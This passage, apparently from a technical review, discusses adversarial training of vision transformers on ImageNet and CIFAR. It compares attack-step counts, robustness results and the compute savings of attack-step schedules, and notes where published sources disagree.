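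AdvXL processes fewer patches by shrinking the images. Using quarter-size images in its first stage lowered the final PGD-20 accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5%. Randomly hiding three quarters of the patches saved the same amount of computation but lowered accuracy to 46.5%, probably because a shrunken image still shows the whole object.

### Step counts in large training runs

The most robust ImageNet models were trained with very few attack steps. The table below draws mainly on lists compiled by Singh's group and by Wang, Li and colleagues. All figures are for AutoAttack at 4/255.

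| Network | Attack steps | Epochs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 1 | 110 | 66.80% | 37.90% |
| XCiT-S12 | 1 | 110 | 72.34% | 41.78% |
| XCiT-L12 | 2 | 110 | 73.76% | 47.60% |
| ViT-B | 2 | 300 | 76.62% | 53.50% |
| ViT-B with ConvStem | 2 | 250 | 76.30% | 54.66% |
| Swin-B | 3 | 300 | 76.16% | 56.16% |
| ConvNeXt-B with ConvStem | 3 | 250 | 75.18% | 56.28% |
| Swin-L | 3 | 300 | 78.90% | 59.60% |
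| ViT-H | 2, then 3 | two stages | 83.90% | 69.80% |
| ViT-g | 2, then 3 | two stages | 83.90% | 71.00% |

The models in these rows differ in size, data and training recipe, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of each attack step. The ViT-B without a ConvStem comes from *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal, 2022), which used two steps of 2.5/255, just enough to reach the edge of the perturbation budget from the original image.

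Published step counts for the same model sometimes differ. Singh's group lists XCiT-L12 with one step, although Debenedetti's paper attributes its 47.60% result to two-step training. For the ConvNeXt-B with a ConvStem that reached 56.3%, the survey by Zhao and colleagues gives two steps and 50 epochs, while Singh's group, which trained the model, gives three steps and 250 epochs.

The survey also lists the ViT-H and ViT-g with "2/3" steps, as does the models' code page, UCSC-VLAA's *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024). According to the original paper, this means the attack has two steps in the first stage and three in the second, so the number of steps does increase, but only once.

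These two networks trained on 5.12 billion samples from DataComp-1B, a collection of captioned pictures from the web, at 84 by 84 pixels. They then trained on 38.4 million ImageNet samples at 224 by 224 and 6.4 million at 336 by 336. Only 0.9% of the samples were attacked with three steps, but these pictures were larger, so they account for about 9% of the computation. The ViT-g's 71.0% was 11.4 points above the previous record, but the network also had a billion parameters and trained on far more data. None of that gain can be credited to the step schedule without a run that kept the number of steps fixed.

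On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, researchers still train transformers with longer attacks. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) used ten-step TRADES and 50 million synthetic images. Its ViT-L reached 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 95.76% clean accuracy. The best earlier convolutional network in the paper's comparison had reached 71.07% under AutoAttack. Among other recent transformer studies, the 2025 fine-tuning work by Ngnawé's group used seven steps, while *SAFER* and the 2026 theoretical study of benign overfitting by Zhang, Ding and colleagues used 20.

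### What a schedule can save

If the number of attack steps rises evenly from one to K, training needs an average of (K + 3)/2 pairs of passes per batch instead of K + 1, and the saving is

$$\frac{K-1}{2(K+1)}$$

If training uses one attack step until almost the end and then switches to K, the saving approaches twice that amount, which is the most a schedule can save without leaving out the attack altogether.

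| Final number of steps | Pairs of passes with a fixed attack | Saving from an even rise | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 17% | 33% |
| 3 | 4 | 25% | 50% |
| 10 | 11 | 41% | 82% |

The operation count from Bartoldson's group gives slightly lower upper limits of 29%, 44% and 78%. The ViT-B timings in *Blacksmith* agree closely with these figures, with one-step training taking 28% less time than PGD-2 and 78% less than PGD-10.

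When training uses only two or three attack steps, other changes can save as much computation as increasing the number of steps during training, or more. AGAT cuts training time by 35%, about twice what an even rise from one step to two would save. In the ViT-H run, using two steps instead of three in the first stage saved about 23% of the total computation. Wang, Li and colleagues estimate that three steps at full resolution on all 5.12 billion samples would have taken about 20 times as much computation as their method. Almost all of the difference comes from picture size, since a 336-by-336-pixel picture has 16 times as many patches as an 84-by-84 one.

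Increasing the number of steps gradually could save more time in ten-step training on CIFAR-10. Wu, Song and colleagues trained a ViT-L for 10,000 epochs on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips, which would have taken about 43 hours at their reported speed, assuming 50,000 images per epoch. Part of the computation in TRADES does not depend on the number of steps, so raising the number evenly from one to ten would save only about a third of that time, or 14 hours. The saving would be worthwhile only if the network stayed as robust, and a transformer trained at 8/255 may need more than one step early on to avoid a collapse.
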